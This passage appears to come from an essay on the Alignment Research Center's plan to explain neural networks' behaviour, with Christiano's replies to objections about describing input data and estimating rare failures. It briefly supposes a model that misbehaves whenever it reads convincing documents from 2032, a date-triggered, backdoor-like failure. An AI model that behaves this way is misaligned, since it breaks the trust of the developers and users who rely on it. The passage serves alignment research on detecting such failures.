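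The gain depends on correct assumptions about the data. Suppose an analyst wants the average of x² and assumes a standard deviation of 1, when the true mean is 1 and the true standard deviation is 1.1. The true average of x² is 1 + 1.21 = 2.21, but the calculation settles at 2 however many samples the analyst collects. After about 80 samples, averaging x² over the samples is more accurate. For real data, ARC would therefore need a much more flexible description. The overview suggests, for example, assuming that the inputs came from a diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into realistic data, and learning its parameters.

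### What becomes of the objections

Christiano's reply largely resolves the worry about where to draw the line inside the network. Under the new rule, nobody can dismiss good behavior as a brute fact, because a model's response to a given input is determined by computation. The reply also clears up the confusion about tools. ARC wants to explain the model's actual success, and the explanation may use facts such as "the calculator gives correct results". It would learn these facts much as models do, by improving predictions, but it would predict various intermediate quantities as well as the raw data.

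Christiano acknowledges, however, that ARC still has to decide how to allocate capacity among facts about the outside world. It would like to learn roughly the same facts as the model. He proposes learning everything about the environment that helps to predict the model's loss, because this should include at least everything the model could have learned from its training. The search would then not need to discover gravity if separate facts about apples and the Moon predicted the loss equally well. But Christiano also prefers simpler facts, and gravity explains both more simply than a list of separate facts does. Whether the search would also learn facts that the model didn't depends on details that ARC hasn't worked out.

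Machine learning would also produce the description of the data, so the description could generalize badly. Christiano accepts that it has to generalize well, but he wants to keep this task separate from the analysis of the model, so that only the model needs the strict treatment. Winer argues for being less strict with the data because nobody has optimized the outside world to fool us. That is a good reason for homework questions, but a weaker one for inputs from people or AI systems that are trying to make the model misbehave.

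The role of goal-based explanations has changed in a similar way. If the vault's guardian is the model under study, ARC must explain the guardian's goals as part of the computation. Shop workers and other AI systems are still part of the outside world, and ARC may have to describe them by their goals.

ARC now proposes to explain everything that training produced inside the network, including the countless patterns of a model's "psychology" that the model itself can't explain. Matolcsi had feared that a search might get lost in these patterns. Christiano says that ARC expects to handle larger models by using more computation, never by leaving out fine detail. For pretraining, a fully general explanation of the model used to be a daunting first step and is now the goal. Explaining everything removes the need to choose what to explain, but only if it takes no more computation than training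 did. Christiano says that these changes move more of the difficulty into the early steps of the plan and make the later ones look more plausible. Matolcsi said that he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

*Returning to ARC* lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals. Christiano thinks ARC could test the idea quickly once it can explain networks in a closed setting, such as a Python interpreter. He also thinks that if the project fails, it will probably fail in that setting first. This order of work is sensible, but success in the closed setting, where the data follow known rules, would not address Matolcsi's original example.

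Other commenters raised a more basic objection, that even a complete explanation doesn't determine what people should ask of it. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the circumstances. The same action can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another, and the weights don't determine which differences matter. Christiano's answer is to proceed in stages. ARC is now working on computational questions, which have precise definitions, and will then turn to observable events, which are still fairly easy to define. The last and hardest stage is to ask whether the diamond is really there, which would require ARC to refer to whatever normally causes the camera images. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but says they are far from complete.

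For rare failures, the description of the inputs may matter as much as the explanation of the model. Suppose the explanation correctly shows that a model will misbehave whenever it reads convincing documents from 2032. The estimated risk then equals the estimated probability of such documents. A description learned from today's data might put that probability at one in a trillion, which would be wrong by a factor of a trillion once 2032 arrives and every document comes from that year. Developers could avoid this error by asking how the model would behave *if* it were 2032, and Christiano wants estimates for conditions that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory. But developers would have to think to ask about the date, or have a way to search many possible conditions for the dangerous ones.
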